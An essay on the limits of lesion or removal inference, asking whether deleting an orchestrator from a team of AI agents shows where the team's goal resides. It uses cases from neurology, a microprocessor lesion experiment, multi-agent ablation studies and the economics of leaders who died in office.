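# Does removing the leader show where a group's goal resides? The limits of lesion inference in collectives of agents

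## What a removal test is and what it could mean for a goal to reside somewhere

A removal test is an experiment in which someone removes or silences part of a working system and records what the system can no longer do. Geneticists delete genes. Neurologists cannot remove human brain tissue at will, so they study people who have lost some to a stroke, an injury or an operation, and they call the loss a lesion. Engineers who build AI systems switch off components one at a time and call the practice ablation. Researchers can do the same to a group by removing one member and watching the rest. If they remove the leader and the group stops pursuing its goal, they may conclude that the goal was in the leader. Neurologists have drawn this kind of conclusion since the nineteenth century, and some of them have doubted the reasoning for almost as long.

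In a hypothetical experiment, a team of six AI agents consists of an orchestrator and five workers. The orchestrator assigns work, passes information between the workers and assembles the result. An experimenter runs the team 100 times and disturbs it partway through each run, say by corrupting a file or feeding one worker a false report. The team still reaches its usual outcome in 90 of those runs. The experimenter then deletes the orchestrator and repeats the 100 disturbed runs, and the team reaches that outcome in 8. Did the goal reside in the orchestrator?

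A *collective* is a set of interacting agents considered as one system. The agents may be AI systems, people, animals or cells. Its *apparent goal* is an outcome that it keeps reaching or returning to. The goal is called "apparent" because a marble in a bowl also keeps returning to the bottom, though nothing in the marble represents the bottom. *Persistence* is the share of runs in which the collective still reaches its usual outcome after a disturbance. The team's persistence is 0.90 with the orchestrator and 0.08 without it. *Removal* means taking a part out of a system, or silencing it, to see what changes.

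A drop that large is about twenty standard errors, so luck does not explain it, and deleting the orchestrator did have an effect. The dispute is over what that effect shows about where the group's goal resides.

### From a lost function to its location

The step from "without this part the function is lost" to "the function is in this part" is called lesion inference. Written out for the team, it runs:

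1. With the orchestrator in place, the team reaches its usual outcome in 90 of 100 disturbed runs.
2. Without the orchestrator, it does so in 8.
3. Apart from the orchestrator's absence, the team is as it was: the five workers function as before.
4. If the loss of a part abolishes a function, and everything else is as it was, then that part performed the function.
5. Therefore the orchestrator performed the function of holding the team to its outcome. The goal resided there.

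Lines 1 and 2 are measurements, and an experimenter can check line 3 with some difficulty. Line 4 is a rule for interpreting results, which more runs cannot confirm. Neuropsychologists call this rule the locality assumption. Crusio (1997) describes it as more or less equating the function of a damaged structure with the defects that the damaged brain shows. Crusio adds that interpreters of lesion studies almost always invoke it, and that it can lead to false conclusions.

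The rule has a respectable history. On 11 April 1861 a man named Leborgne was admitted to the surgical ward of the Bicêtre hospital, near Paris, with a gangrenous infection of the right leg. For twenty-one years he had said almost nothing except the syllable "tan". The surgeon, Paul Broca, found that he understood nearly everything. When asked how long he had been at the hospital, Leborgne opened his hand four times and then pointed with a single finger, correctly indicating twenty-one years. He died six days after his arrival on the ward, and at the autopsy Broca found a cavity the size of a hen's egg in the left half of the brain. Loss of speech had been the only symptom for the first ten years, before paralysis set in, so Broca argued that the early damage had stayed within the frontal lobe, most probably in the fold called the third frontal convolution.

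Broca stated the rule explicitly: if the lesions that abolish speech always occupied one particular convolution, one could "hardly fail to admit" that this convolution was the seat of speech. He took this rule for granted and was cautious only about the data, which he thought made the frontal lobe "extremely probable" as the seat and the particular convolution merely possible.

The most famous case of the following century is Henry Molaison, long known only as H.M. On 1 September 1953 a surgeon removed the inner parts of both his temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus, to try to relieve severe epilepsy. *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions* (Scoville and Milner, 1957) reports the results of psychological testing nineteen months later. His IQ was 112, compared with 104 before the operation. Yet he gave the date as March 1953 and did not remember a conversation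 that had ended just before he entered the room. His early memories seemed normal.

Scoville and Milner also examined nine other patients with removals of varying extent. Every patient with damage to the hippocampus on both sides had impaired memory. A patient who had lost only neighbouring tissue further forward had excellent memory, and removal on one side alone caused no lasting memory loss. So brain surgery as such did not cause the impairment. This comparison is worth copying with the invented team, by deleting each worker in turn. If persistence collapsed whichever member was deleted, its collapse after the orchestrator's deletion would not set the orchestrator apart.

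### Dissociations, and Jackson's objection

Leborgne and H.M. both show a *single dissociation*, in which damage takes away one ability and leaves another. This pattern does not establish that the two abilities are independent. If speaking and understanding use the same machinery but speaking is harder, moderate damage anywhere in that machinery could leave a patient unable to speak but still able to understand. Broca therefore concluded too much from the pattern when he claimed that a faculty which can perish alone is "obviously" independent of all the others.

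A *double dissociation* answers this objection. Damage in one place takes speech and spares understanding, while damage in another place does the reverse. Carl Wernicke, a generation after Broca, described patients of the reverse kind, who talked fluently in jumbled sentences and could not follow what others said. Speech cannot be both harder and easier than understanding, so a difference in difficulty no longer explains the pattern. In the team, a double dissociation would look like this: deleting the orchestrator ends persistence but leaves the quality of each worker's output alone, whereas deleting one of the workers spoils the output and leaves persistence alone. (Even a double dissociation can mislead, though it is a good deal better than a single one.)

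The London neurologist John Hughlings Jackson argued in *On the Nature of the Duality of the Brain* (1874) that locating "the damage which destroys speech" and locating speech were "two different things". He accepted that damage on the left destroys speech, and even believed that the back part of Broca's convolution was the part most often damaged, but he still would not locate speech there.

A speechless patient still understands the sentence "gold is yellow", so the brain must still contain processes for words. Jackson supposed that these lay in the undamaged right half. Such a patient may even swear when annoyed. The patient has lost one of several uses of words, the ability to combine them into a proposition, aloud or silently. Jackson called the left half the "leading" half for words, which allows the right half a substantial role too. The same doubt applies to the team that lost its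 leader, though by argument and not by experiment. "The goal is gone" may be too coarse a description, because each worker might still have the target in its instructions and still correct its own mistakes. The team might have lost only the ability to combine the workers' output.

Brain imaging has since given Jackson some support. In *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M*, Thiebaut de Schotten, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2015) reconstructed the lesions of Leborgne and H.M. from scans and laid them over an atlas of brain connections drawn from 129 healthy adults. In both men, the damage had cut connections to areas far from the lesion. They argue that locating a symptom may not be the same as locating a function. Some neuropsychologists accept localisation but take it to mean less. According to *Neuropsychology of Consciousness*, a localisation means only that an area houses a "hub"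 in the brain's organisation of a function, and other areas may also take part.

### Necessary and sufficient

A clean removal establishes necessity. Suppose someone is boiling water on a gas stove that has no igniter, with matches and a lighter in the kitchen. The gas is necessary, because the water stays cold without it, but it is not sufficient, because it also has to be lit. Once the gas is on, a match is sufficient to light the burner, but it is not necessary, because the lighter would also work. If the lighter were already gone, the matches would be necessary too. Removing things one at a time therefore shows what is necessary given everything else in the kitchen.

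Fellows (2012), in *Group Studies in Experimental Neuropsychology*, describes the inference from brain damage in two steps. It can establish that a region is necessary for a behaviour, and this supports, but does not prove, the claim that the region is critical for some mental process. Brain researchers once hoped to close the gap by also recording which areas become active during a task, and so to find the area that is both necessary and sufficient for each function. Genon, Reid and colleagues (2018), in *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region*, write that this hope ended in "conceptual mourning". Different systems in the brain can produce the same behaviour, so for a given function there may be no area that is both necessary and sufficient.

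### Four things "the goal resides in X" can mean

Grant that the five workers are unharmed and that the orchestrator is necessary. The sentence "the goal resides in the orchestrator" is still ambiguous, because very different teams would all invite it:

- The orchestrator stores the target. A description of the outcome is in its instructions and nowhere else, and the workers receive only piecemeal tasks. After the deletion no member has anything to steer by.
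- The orchestrator compares and corrects. The target sits in a plan file that all six agents can read, but only the orchestrator checks the work against the file and orders repairs. After the deletion the target is still on the disk and the errors stay where they are.
- The orchestrator only enables the others to act. Every worker has the target and would notice a deviation, but all messages pass through the orchestrator and the workers wait for its go-ahead. After the deletion five agents sit idle, each with the goal intact.
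- The goal belongs to the whole team and to no part of it.

Another invented example shows what a goal of the whole could be. Two workers revise a draft in turn. One cuts a tenth of its length, and the other then adds one page of detail. If the draft has *L* pages before a round, it has 0.9*L* + 1 pages after it. A ten-page draft therefore stays at ten pages, and any distance from ten shrinks by a tenth with every round. If someone doubles the draft to twenty pages, it is back within a page of ten after 22 rounds. Neither worker's instructions mention ten pages. That length is the one page added divided by the one tenth cut, and neither worker has both numbers. The orchestrator only carries the draft back and forth, but without it the draft stops returning to ten pages.

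Neuroscience has a precedent for this last view. According to *From Action to Cognition* (Ptak, Doganci and Bourgeois, 2021), Karl Lashley removed pieces of cortex from rats and concluded that brain function depended on how much tissue he removed, not on its location.

In all four teams, deleting the orchestrator could reduce persistence from 90 runs in 100 to about 8. Evidence favours one hypothesis over another only to the extent that it is more probable under the first, and a collapse is likely under all four. The result would therefore not distinguish among them, though it would rule out some other hypotheses, such as that the orchestrator did nothing or that the workers could carry on without it. The distinction matters to anyone who wants to change what the team does. A new orchestrator with new instructions should change the outcome if the old one stored the target, but may restore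 the old outcome if the old one only enabled the other agents.

### The inference in a 2026 experiment

Researchers who build teams of AI agents routinely use removal tests. *ORCH* (Zhou and Chan, 2026) tested a system of the same name on exam questions and arithmetic problems. One language model splits each question into three sub-questions. Three models from different companies (OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, DeepSeek-chat and xAI's Grok-2) then write one analysis each, and a merging model reads the analyses and picks the answer. On 300 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test with ten options per question, ORCH answered 73.3% correctly, compared with 55.7% for the best single model, DeepSeek.

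Zhou and Chan then removed Grok, a worker, and kept the splitting and merging steps. Accuracy fell to 0.700. They concluded that the full system's performance comes from "genuine cooperative effects" and not from any single strongest model.

The reasoning has the same form as the argument about the orchestrator but the opposite conclusion. A small loss after a removal is taken as a reason to locate the performance in the cooperation. By the same rule, a large drop in accuracy would have been a reason to locate it in Grok.

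The evidence for the conclusion is also weak. The gap between 0.733 and 0.700 is ten questions out of 300. Zhou and Chan report a significance test of the two-agent version against DeepSeek alone, but the conclusion depends on a different comparison. By the formula behind their figures, a ten-question gap would count as significant only if there were at most 26 questions that only one of the two versions got right. On MMLU, an easier test, there were 28 such questions between two versions of ORCH that had the same three agents and differed only in how the system assigned their roles.

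Even a firmer drop would not show what Grok contributed. Grok may have added something particular to it, or just a third analysis for the merging model to read, which a second call to DeepSeek could have supplied. The two-agent version also beat DeepSeek alone by fourteen percentage points, but the splitting and merging may account for as much of that margin as cooperation between different models. Running a single model through every step of the pipeline would help separate the two effects, but Zhou and Chan do not include that configuration in their comparison.

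## The microprocessor experiment: parts that are necessary but not responsible

It is hard to say how often lesion inference picks the wrong place in a brain or a team, because nobody can look up where a brain keeps a memory or where a team keeps its goal. If people designed the system, the inference can be checked against the plans. Scientists have therefore tried it on a computer chip and, in thought experiments, on radios.

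In his 1961 essay *The Brain as an Engineering Problem*, the psychologist Richard Gregory gave the example of a radio that may howl when any one of several resistors is removed. He pointed out that this doesn't mean the resistors are there to suppress howling, because the howl is what the rest of the circuit does without them. Yet physiologists who got a similar result from the brain had written of "suppressor regions".

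Lazebnik (2002), in *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, imagined how biologists who knew no physics would study a large supply of working radios. They remove the parts one at a time. A postdoc finds a wire whose loss stops the music, traces it to a long extendable metal object, and names that object the Most Important Component. A graduate student in another laboratory then finds a graphite object that the radio needs, and shows that it can play without the metal one. Some radios turn out to need the metal object while apparently identical radios need the graphite one, and somebody eventually discovers a switch that determines which object is needed. The two objects are presumably aerials for different wavebands. Every removal result in the story is correct, but the argument over which component matters most is still a waste of time.

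### Disabling 3,510 transistors one at a time

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, ran a lesion experiment on a simulated MOS 6502, the processor used in the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Another group had dissolved the casing of real chips in hot sulfuric acid, photographed the silicon and worked out how all 3,510 transistors connect. The resulting simulation is accurate enough to run the console's games.

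Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours". They disabled each transistor in turn and tried to start each game. They counted a game as lost if the system failed to draw its first frame.

| Games that no longer started | Transistors | Share of the chip |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,565 | 45% |
| All three | 1,560 | 44% |
| Two | 200 | 6% |
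| One | 186 | 5% |

(The counts add up to 3,511, one more than the chip has. The slip is in the published paper and makes no difference to the argument.)

The first-frame measure is crude. A chip that drew one frame and crashed on the next would count as unharmed, so the 1,565 transistors in the top row may not all be idle.

Removing some of the 186 transistors in the bottom row stops Donkey Kong but not the other two games, a pattern that would lead a neurologist to speak of a Donkey Kong area. Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading" because the transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that are not specific to any game. Their own wording shows how easy it is to slip from necessity to responsibility. In the preprint, Jonas and Kording (2016) wrote that one might conclude these transistors were "uniquely responsible" for a game. They changed this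 to "uniquely necessary" in the published version, and the experiment can support only a claim of necessity.

### How part of an adder comes to look like part of Donkey Kong

A transistor is a switch with three terminals, in which a voltage on one connects the other two. Engineers combine a few transistors into a gate. In a NAND gate, the output wire normally sits at a high voltage, which stands for 1. Two transistors in a row lead from that wire to ground, one controlled by input A and the other by input B. The output falls to 0 only if both are on.

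An adder can use this gate to determine when to carry. Binary addition works column by column like ordinary addition, except that a column overflows at two instead of ten. If both numbers have a 1 in a column, the adder must carry a 1 into the next column.

If we hold the A transistor permanently on, the gate outputs 0 whenever B is 1, whatever A is. This changes the output for only one of the four combinations of A and B. When A is 0 and B is 1, the adder may carry a 1 that it should not. If the damaged gate is in the column worth 4, the adder gives 3 + 4 as 15, which is the correct 7 plus a stray 8, but still gives 4 + 3 as 7.

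Whether this damage stops a game therefore depends on which sums the game needs to start. If Donkey Kong needs 3 + 4 and the other games need only 4 + 3, the damage will stop only Donkey Kong. An experimenter could repeat the test a thousand times with the same result, and would be right to conclude that disabling this transistor prevents Donkey Kong from starting. But the transistor would still be part of an adder that all three games use.

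This example is a simplification, and Jonas and Kording do not trace the 186 transistors individually. *The Giant Hippocampus* (Seol, 2026) gives a slightly different account, in which the transistors belong to general circuits for storing numbers and decoding instructions. It does not matter here which account is right, because on either one a game-specific loss comes from a general-purpose part.

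So where was Donkey Kong? On the original console it was in the cartridge, and in the simulation it was in a file holding the cartridge's contents. The chip reads those instructions and carries them out, as it would for any other game. The right answer was therefore not among the 3,510 candidates, and the inference still produced a list of transistors. A removal test can only choose among the parts that someone thought to remove. If a team's target sits in a plan file, an experimenter who deletes agents one by one might end up with an agent's name in much the same way. (That step from chips to teams is an argument; the experiment was on a chip.)

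### How much the chip experiment proves

Jonas and Kording write that the lesions might have been more informative if they could have made the processor perform the same mathematical operation at every step. This seems right but incomplete. A chip that only adds still needs its clock and the circuits that fetch and decode instructions, so disabling those would stop the addition too. The experimenter would also want a second program, such as one that only copies numbers, and would look for transistors whose loss stops the adding but not the copying. That search would probably find the adder, because one part of the chip does the adding. Running Donkey Kong takes many parts doing different jobs, and perhaps so does "pursuing the goal" in a team of agents, which includes storing a target, comparing the work with it, ordering repairs and passing messages.

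A more hostile reply comes from the SelfAwarePatterns blog post *Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor? Is that a relevant question?* It points out that damage to a specific region of the brain very often causes a specific loss, whereas damage to the chip mostly stopped every game or none. The post attributes this difference to the chip being a general-purpose machine that runs games as software, while a brain has much more of its function built into its physical structure. It therefore considers starting Donkey Kong the wrong thing to measure, like damaging people's brains and asking only whether they could still play the game. The post recommends testing the chip's general computing abilities instead.

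This is a good objection to drawing conclusions about brains from the microprocessor experiment, and a reason to hesitate before dismissing a century of neurology. The objection is much weaker for a team of AI agents, because a language model is also general-purpose, which makes the team more like the chip than the brain in this respect. The same orchestrator can run a software project or a literature search, depending on its instructions.

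One reader commented under the post that the lesions were too small, and that disabling whole groups of transistors, such as those for graphics or for controls, would be a fairer comparison. An orchestrator is one agent in six, a larger share of its system than one transistor in 3,510. Jonas and Kording accept that removing the console's entire graphics chip might roughly separate functions, but deny that this would amount to understanding. Their standard is stricter than it needs to be for deciding where something resides. An experimenter who removed the graphics chip and lost the picture in every game would be right to say that the chip produced the picture. But this would not help the experimenter locate Donkey Kong, so a larger lesion helps only if the larger piece performs the function in question.

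Brains also differ from chips in modularity, redundancy and the way they fail. These differences do not all favour lesion inference:

- Modularity would help it, since a lesion that removes exactly one module is easier to interpret. But Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* asks what the modules of the brain are, and notes that nobody knows whether the brain has a chip-like hierarchy at all. A team is better off here, because its members at least come as separate agents.
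- Redundancy makes the inference less reliable. If surviving parts take over the work, a removal may show no loss even though the missing part normally did something important.
- Graded failure is an advantage, provided that the measure is graded too. The chip either drew a frame or didn't. A team's persistence can fall to any value between 0.90 and zero, so a partial contribution has a chance of showing up.

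Jonas and Kording warn against generalising from processors to brains, but they see little reason to expect the same methods to work better on brains. It seems fair that they leave defenders of lesion inference to explain which difference between processors and brains would make the inference valid, and how.

### The defence from necessity

Many neuropsychologists would answer that lesion studies only need to show necessity. Moore, Demeyere and colleagues (2023) say in *Lesion mapping in neuropsychological research* that lesion studies have an advantage over brain scanning because they can identify regions that a function needs, and not just regions that take part in it.

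*Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses* quotes the neurobiologist Paul Grobstein, who denied that lesions can prove even that a circuit is necessary. Damage in one place may change how a distant part behaves, preventing a circuit that could have supported the behaviour from doing so. According to the paper, this objection holds in some circumstances, but necessity can be inferred when, for example, the link between lesion and symptom stays the same over time and across individuals.

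The simulated chip meets both conditions because it behaves identically on every run and no transistor takes over another's function. If lesions can show necessity in any system, they should be able to show it in this one.

Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor by forcing it permanently on rather than removing it, which limits what their results show. Suppose a transistor connects a storage circuit to wires that the whole chip shares. A game that never uses that circuit might still crash, because the stuck transistor keeps feeding unwanted signals onto the shared wires. The game needs the transistor to stay off, and might run perfectly well if someone cut it out. Strictly, the experiment shows which games cannot start with a given transistor stuck on, and cutting the transistors out might have given different counts.

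With that reservation, the defence succeeds, but it doesn't support the claim that Donkey Kong resides in a transistor, because the transistor's necessity was never in doubt.

### Control tasks

The three games did teach the experimenters something that a single game could not. Suppose they had tested only one. Averaged over the three games, the number of transistors whose loss stops any given game is

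1,560 + (2/3 × 200) + (1/3 × 186) ≈ 1,755.

Each of these 1,755 transistors would have looked necessary for the game, and the data would not have distinguished one from another. Testing the other two games leaves only about 62 that are necessary for this game alone. Most of the transistors ruled out are among the 1,560 that stop all three games, and nobody would say that Donkey Kong resides in a part such as the clock, which every game needs.

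Neuroscientists make the same comparison when they look for a dissociation. *Methods matter*, a primer on interference experiments in animals, describes dissociation as the classic ground for inferring a causal link. A *control task* is a behaviour that should survive the removal if the missing part served only the function under study.

The following version of the check for the six-agent team rests on argument, not experiment. The experimenter picks control tasks unrelated to the apparent goal, such as converting a folder of files from one format to another, and has the team do them 100 times with the orchestrator and 100 times without it. The results show whether removing the orchestrator affects other behaviour in the same way as it affects persistence. The worker deletions recommended in the previous section test something different, which is whether removing other agents has the same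 effect on persistence.

Suppose the team converts the files in 95 of 100 runs with the orchestrator and in 4 without it. The orchestrator then resembles the 1,560 transistors. Persistence fell from 0.90 to 0.08, but the team also lost nearly everything else it could do, and the simplest explanation is that it stopped working. The result provides very little evidence about this goal in particular.

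Failing the check leaves open whether the goal was in the orchestrator. An orchestrator could carry every message and also hold the only copy of the target, and deleting it would then ruin both tasks.

If file conversion fell only from 95 to 91, the collapse of persistence would need a more specific explanation. Intermediate results are harder to interpret. A fall from 95 to 50 is 37 percentage points smaller than the fall in persistence, and with 100 runs in each condition that gap is more than five standard errors. As with any single dissociation, a difference in difficulty between the two tasks could still explain the gap. A useful control is therefore about as hard as the main task, which the experimenter can check by testing whether removing a worker lowers performance equally on both.

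The control job should also depend on the team's usual way of dividing work and passing messages. If each worker can do the job alone, it will survive the deletion of the orchestrator whatever the orchestrator did, and the check becomes too easy to pass. But if the job needs both functions and only the orchestrator can perform either, deletion is bound to end it. A team in which all messages go through one agent will fail any fair version of this check. This is a weakness of deletion as a method, and a reason to look for a way to remove the orchestrator without stopping the messages.

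Another goal is also a useful control. The experimenter gives the same six agents a different target, confirms that they return to it after disturbances, and deletes the orchestrator again. If the agents no longer return to any target, the team needs its orchestrator to persist toward any goal. This control is the closest match to running three games on one chip. It can reveal a case that file conversion would miss, where the team can do routine work without the orchestrator but needs it to correct errors of any kind.

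Passing all of these checks would still not prove that the goal resided in the orchestrator. Each of the 186 transistors passed the equivalent check against two control games, yet none of them contained a game. Jonas and Kording had tested the transistors only on the games they ran, and they did not expect the transistors' importance to carry over to other games.

The same thing could easily happen in a team. Suppose that the workers can message one another, that all six agents can read the target in a plan file, and that only the orchestrator has permission to overwrite existing files. If the experimenter deletes the orchestrator and then corrupts a file, the workers notice the damage but cannot replace the file. They can still do the control task, converting files, because it only creates new ones. The deletion would therefore end persistence and spare the control task, even though the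 team had lost only a permission. An experimenter who suspected this could add another control, asking the team to restore a damaged file unrelated to the target. If the team failed at that too, the orchestrator would no longer look specific to the goal. If it succeeded, that would rule out one rival explanation, but others that nobody had thought of testing would remain.

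## Choosing how to take a member out: deletion, replacement or imagined absence

Deleting the orchestrator deprives the workers of the messages that passed through it as well as whatever it contributed itself. An experimenter could instead run the orchestrator's instructions on a different language model, rewrite the instructions, or leave the team alone and ask a language model to guess how it would have done without the orchestrator. These are different experiments and can give opposite answers, though researchers might describe any of them as testing the team without its orchestrator.

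Even a single paper can use "removing" in several senses. *SAGE* (2026) tests three agents that build a fraud detector together. The experimenters removed the first agent by withholding its data analysis from the other two. They replaced the second, which chooses an algorithm, with a fixed algorithm, and they skipped the repeated rounds in which the third improves the detector. The detector's accuracy score fell by 36% without the third agent and by 26% without the second, and the paper ranks the third as the most critical. But only the second agent was replaced with a reasonable default. If it had been removed with no algorithm in its place, there would have been no detector, and the ranking would have reversed.

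*PublicAgent* (2025) removes members in yet another way, taking specialist agents out of a data-analysis team one at a time and letting the orchestrator do the missing agent's work. This measures how much better a specialist does the job than a generalist. A small loss would not have shown that the job was unnecessary, because the orchestrator was still there to do it.

### A score that depends on the intervention

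Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents That Matter*, build the choice of experiment into the definition of a member's score. Let ν(*S*) be the team's average performance when the experimenter applies an intervention to the members in the set *S* and leaves everyone else alone. The *leave-one-out* score of member *i* is

score(*i*) = ν({*i*}) − ν(∅),

where ∅ is the empty set, so that ν(∅) is the performance of the original team. For the invented six-agent team, deleting the orchestrator gives 0.08 − 0.90 = −0.82.

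The score is easy to misread because a high value means the intervention helps. Under deletion, the member the team needs most therefore has the lowest score. When Lu and colleagues deleted the highest-scoring member from teams doing office tasks, the success rate rose by 3.5 percentage points and the models processed 26.5% less text.

They tested teams on four benchmarks:

- PlanCraft, where agents craft items in a text version of the game Minecraft
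- WorkBench, a set of office tasks such as scheduling and email
- BrowseComp-Plus, which asks research questions about a fixed collection of documents
- LiveCodeBench, a set of problems from programming contests

Each benchmark had four types of team, each with a different communication structure. In independent teams the workers do not communicate, and in decentralised teams they all exchange findings. In centralised teams they communicate only with an orchestrator, and in hybrid teams they communicate with both an orchestrator and each other. The centralised PlanCraft team consists of an orchestrator and five workers, like the invented team. Its orchestrator cannot craft anything. It divides up the task, advises the workers, decides when to stop and writes the final answer.

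Lu and colleagues compared four interventions on a team member: deleting it, asking a language model to guess the effect of its absence, running its role on a different model (GPT-OSS-120B), and giving it a prompt rewritten by an automatic optimiser. All the agents otherwise ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and each team attempted 100 tasks three times. The study measured task success, not persistence after a disturbance, so any conclusion about apparent goals rests on argument rather than direct evidence.

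### Concentrated and spread-out importance

To compare the interventions, Lu and colleagues calculated how evenly the scores were distributed among the members. They ignored the signs, divided each score by the total to get a share *p*, and computed the normalised entropy

*H* = −(1 / log *n*) × Σ *p* log *p*

for a team of *n* members. *H* is 0 if one member has the whole total and 1 if all the shares are equal.

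In centralised PlanCraft teams, *H* was 0.580 under deletion and 0.929 under model replacement. In a team of six, *H* would be about 0.58 if one member had 72% of the total importance and the others shared the rest equally. It would be about 0.93 if that member's share were about 38%. Importance was therefore more concentrated when experimenters deleted members than when they kept every role and changed the model. Lu and colleagues explain the difference by saying that deletion picks out the members whose absence disrupts the system.

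These two figures come from Shapley values, which average a member's effect over many combinations of members. With leave-one-out scores the order reverses:

| Intervention in centralised PlanCraft teams | *H* from Shapley values | *H* from leave-one-out scores |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.580 | 0.534 |
| Guessed absence | 0.422 | 0.751 |
| Different model | 0.929 | 0.387 |
| Rewritten prompt | 0.811 | 0.947 |

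Deletion and model replacement can be compared in eight cases, covering four benchmarks for each of two structures with an orchestrator. Replacement spreads importance more widely than deletion in all eight by Shapley values, but in only six by leave-one-out scores. The general pattern is fairly robust, although its clearest example depends on the scoring method.

Entropy also does not reflect the size of the effects. The typical Shapley value under model replacement was about 0.012, or roughly one task in a hundred. Random variation among values that small would make importance look widely shared even if no member's model mattered.

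The effect sizes are more convincing. By Shapley values, deleting the orchestrator lowered success by 0.16 to 0.34 in every team that had one. Running its role on the other model changed success by between −0.04 and +0.03.

The second result does not show that the orchestrator is unimportant. The new model received the old instructions, tools and connections, so if the team's goal was in those instructions, it remained after the replacement. The effect would also be small if the orchestrator only checked the work or passed messages, provided the new model could do that too. Replacing the model therefore does little to locate a goal.

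The result also depends on the substitute. Lu and colleagues tried five smaller models in other PlanCraft teams. The smallest, Llama-3.2-3B, took almost no useful actions, so replacing a member with it was much like deleting that member. *MAS-Orchestra* (2026) describes a case where the orchestrator's model did matter. With the same workers, models trained to follow instructions were better orchestrators than models trained to reason at length, which tended to solve the task themselves and then delegate it to a single worker.

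Rewriting a member's prompt instead tests whether that member has room to improve. On LiveCodeBench, only one agent, the Coder, can edit the program. Deleting it lowered success by more than 0.6 in the teams without an orchestrator, but improving its prompt raised success by only 0.02 to 0.03.

### When the program stops

Some teams cannot run without a particular member, so the experimenter has no performance to measure. A common solution is to record a score of zero. *HiveMind* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this for a team of seven agents that trade shares. Three analysts study news, prices and company accounts, three more agents turn their analyses into optimistic, pessimistic and neutral outlooks, and a trader makes the decisions. Seven agents can form 128 combinations, counting the empty one. Xia and colleagues ran only the 49 that contain the trader, at least one analyst and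 a path between them, and scored the other 79 as zero.

A trading team without a trader makes no trades, so the zero makes sense. But removing a trader that decided by tossing a coin would also give zero, because the zero reflects the trader's position as the last step in the team's process, however good or bad its decisions are.

Suppose that deleting the orchestrator from the six-agent team crashed the program. By this convention, its score would be 0 − 0.90 = −0.90, whether it held the only copy of the target or did nothing except forward messages. The score depends only on the success rate of the intact team. Reporting it treats the crash as a measurement of how much the orchestrator mattered.

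Lu and colleagues warn that the convention mixes up a member's contribution to the task with its role in keeping the system running. Their own deletion scores probably depend on it. They report how much text the models processed to evaluate every combination of members, and how much to evaluate only the combinations connected by communication links. In a centralised team, the smaller set omits groups of workers with no orchestrator to connect them. The full set always required more text for the other three interventions, but for deletion the two totals are identical on all four benchmarks. The most likely explanation is that groups of workers without an orchestrator never ran and were given a score of zero. If so, the value of 0.580 partly reflects that scoring rule, and nobody observed what five workers would do without a leader.

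An experimenter can prevent the confusion by recording three possible results instead of the usual two: the team reached the outcome, it ran but missed the outcome, or it did not run. In the invented experiment, 92 runs failed after the deletion. If the program crashed in 85 of them, the experiment provides very little evidence about steering.

### Guessing instead of running

Lu and colleagues gave a model, the judge, transcripts of a run by the full team. They instructed it to disregard certain members and predict whether the others would have succeeded. Evaluating every combination of members on PlanCraft cost about $7 with these predictions and $264 with real deletions.

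*R*² measures how well the judges' predictions matched the results of real deletions. It is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always giving the true average, and negative for worse ones. In centralised PlanCraft teams the four judges scored between −11.9 and −39.5, so their squared errors were about 13 to 40 times as large as those from always giving the average. On individual PlanCraft tasks the judges were wrong in 30% to 52% of cases, mostly because they predicted success where the team failed. Stronger models were not consistently better, and neither voting nor self-criticism reliably helped.

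The judges still put the combinations of centralised PlanCraft members in roughly the right order, with rank correlations of 0.67 to 0.80. *R*² reached 0.96 for independent teams on LiveCodeBench, where a judge mainly has to notice whether the one agent that can write code is present.

One reason for the excessive optimism may be that the transcripts come from a complete team. The workers' messages already reflect the orchestrator's advice, and a judge cannot easily work out what the workers would have done without it. Another may be that teams without an orchestrator got a zero by rule. If so, a judge that expected them to solve some tasks might have been right about the workers and still looked too optimistic.

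### Two members with the same role

Real deletion can also make a member look unimportant when it is not. The WorkBench teams include two agents with identical instructions and tools for customer records and email. If an experimenter deletes either one, the other can still do the work. Most members of the full team had leave-one-out scores near zero. Someone who relied on these scores might conclude that the team needed neither agent to handle the email.

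Shapley values are less vulnerable because they include combinations in which the twin is already missing. In the WorkBench teams without an orchestrator, the two methods ranked the members differently, with correlations of only 0.50 and 0.10.

Deleting one agent may cause no visible loss even if the surviving agent does not change its behaviour. If two agents each have a copy of the target, the experimenter has to delete both to see a loss. A team of six has 15 pairs, so testing every pair is feasible, but these tests would still miss copies held by three or more agents.

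### Leaders who died in office

Economists who study heads of government rely on cases in which a successor takes over, because they cannot remove a leader and keep the office empty. In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken (2005) studied leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents. The timing of such deaths should not depend on the economy, whereas the timing of elections and coups often does. Their sample covers 130 countries between 1945 and 2000 and includes 57 such deaths with enough data on economic growth. For each death, they compared average growth in the five years before it with that in the five years after.

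Growth fell by only 0.1 percentage points on average, but the individual changes, up or down, were unusually large. Their variance was 31% higher than these countries' ordinary fluctuations would produce. In China, for example, growth averaged 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% afterwards. Jones and Olken estimate that a leader one standard deviation better than another adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth. They detected an effect in autocracies but not in democracies.

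A successor took over in each case, so the study tests replacement rather than absence. This is like running the orchestrator's role on another model, except that a new president may also bring new aims. In Jones and Olken's equations, the extra variance is proportional to 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation in quality between one leader and the next. If successors closely resemble their predecessors, ρ is near 1 and the test detects nothing, however much leaders matter. The result for democracies may mean that their leaders have little influence on growth, or that one leader is much like the next. It is no evidence that a democracy would do equally well with nobody in charge.

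The average was near zero because better successors cancelled out worse ones. An experimenter who tries several substitute models in an AI team and averages the results could miss a real effect in the same way.

Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020), in *Do CEOs Matter?*, came closer to testing absence by studying hospitalised chief executives. Their firms' profitability and investment changed significantly, while the hospitalisation of other senior executives had no similar effect. Deputies may still have filled in, so the post was probably not empty even then.

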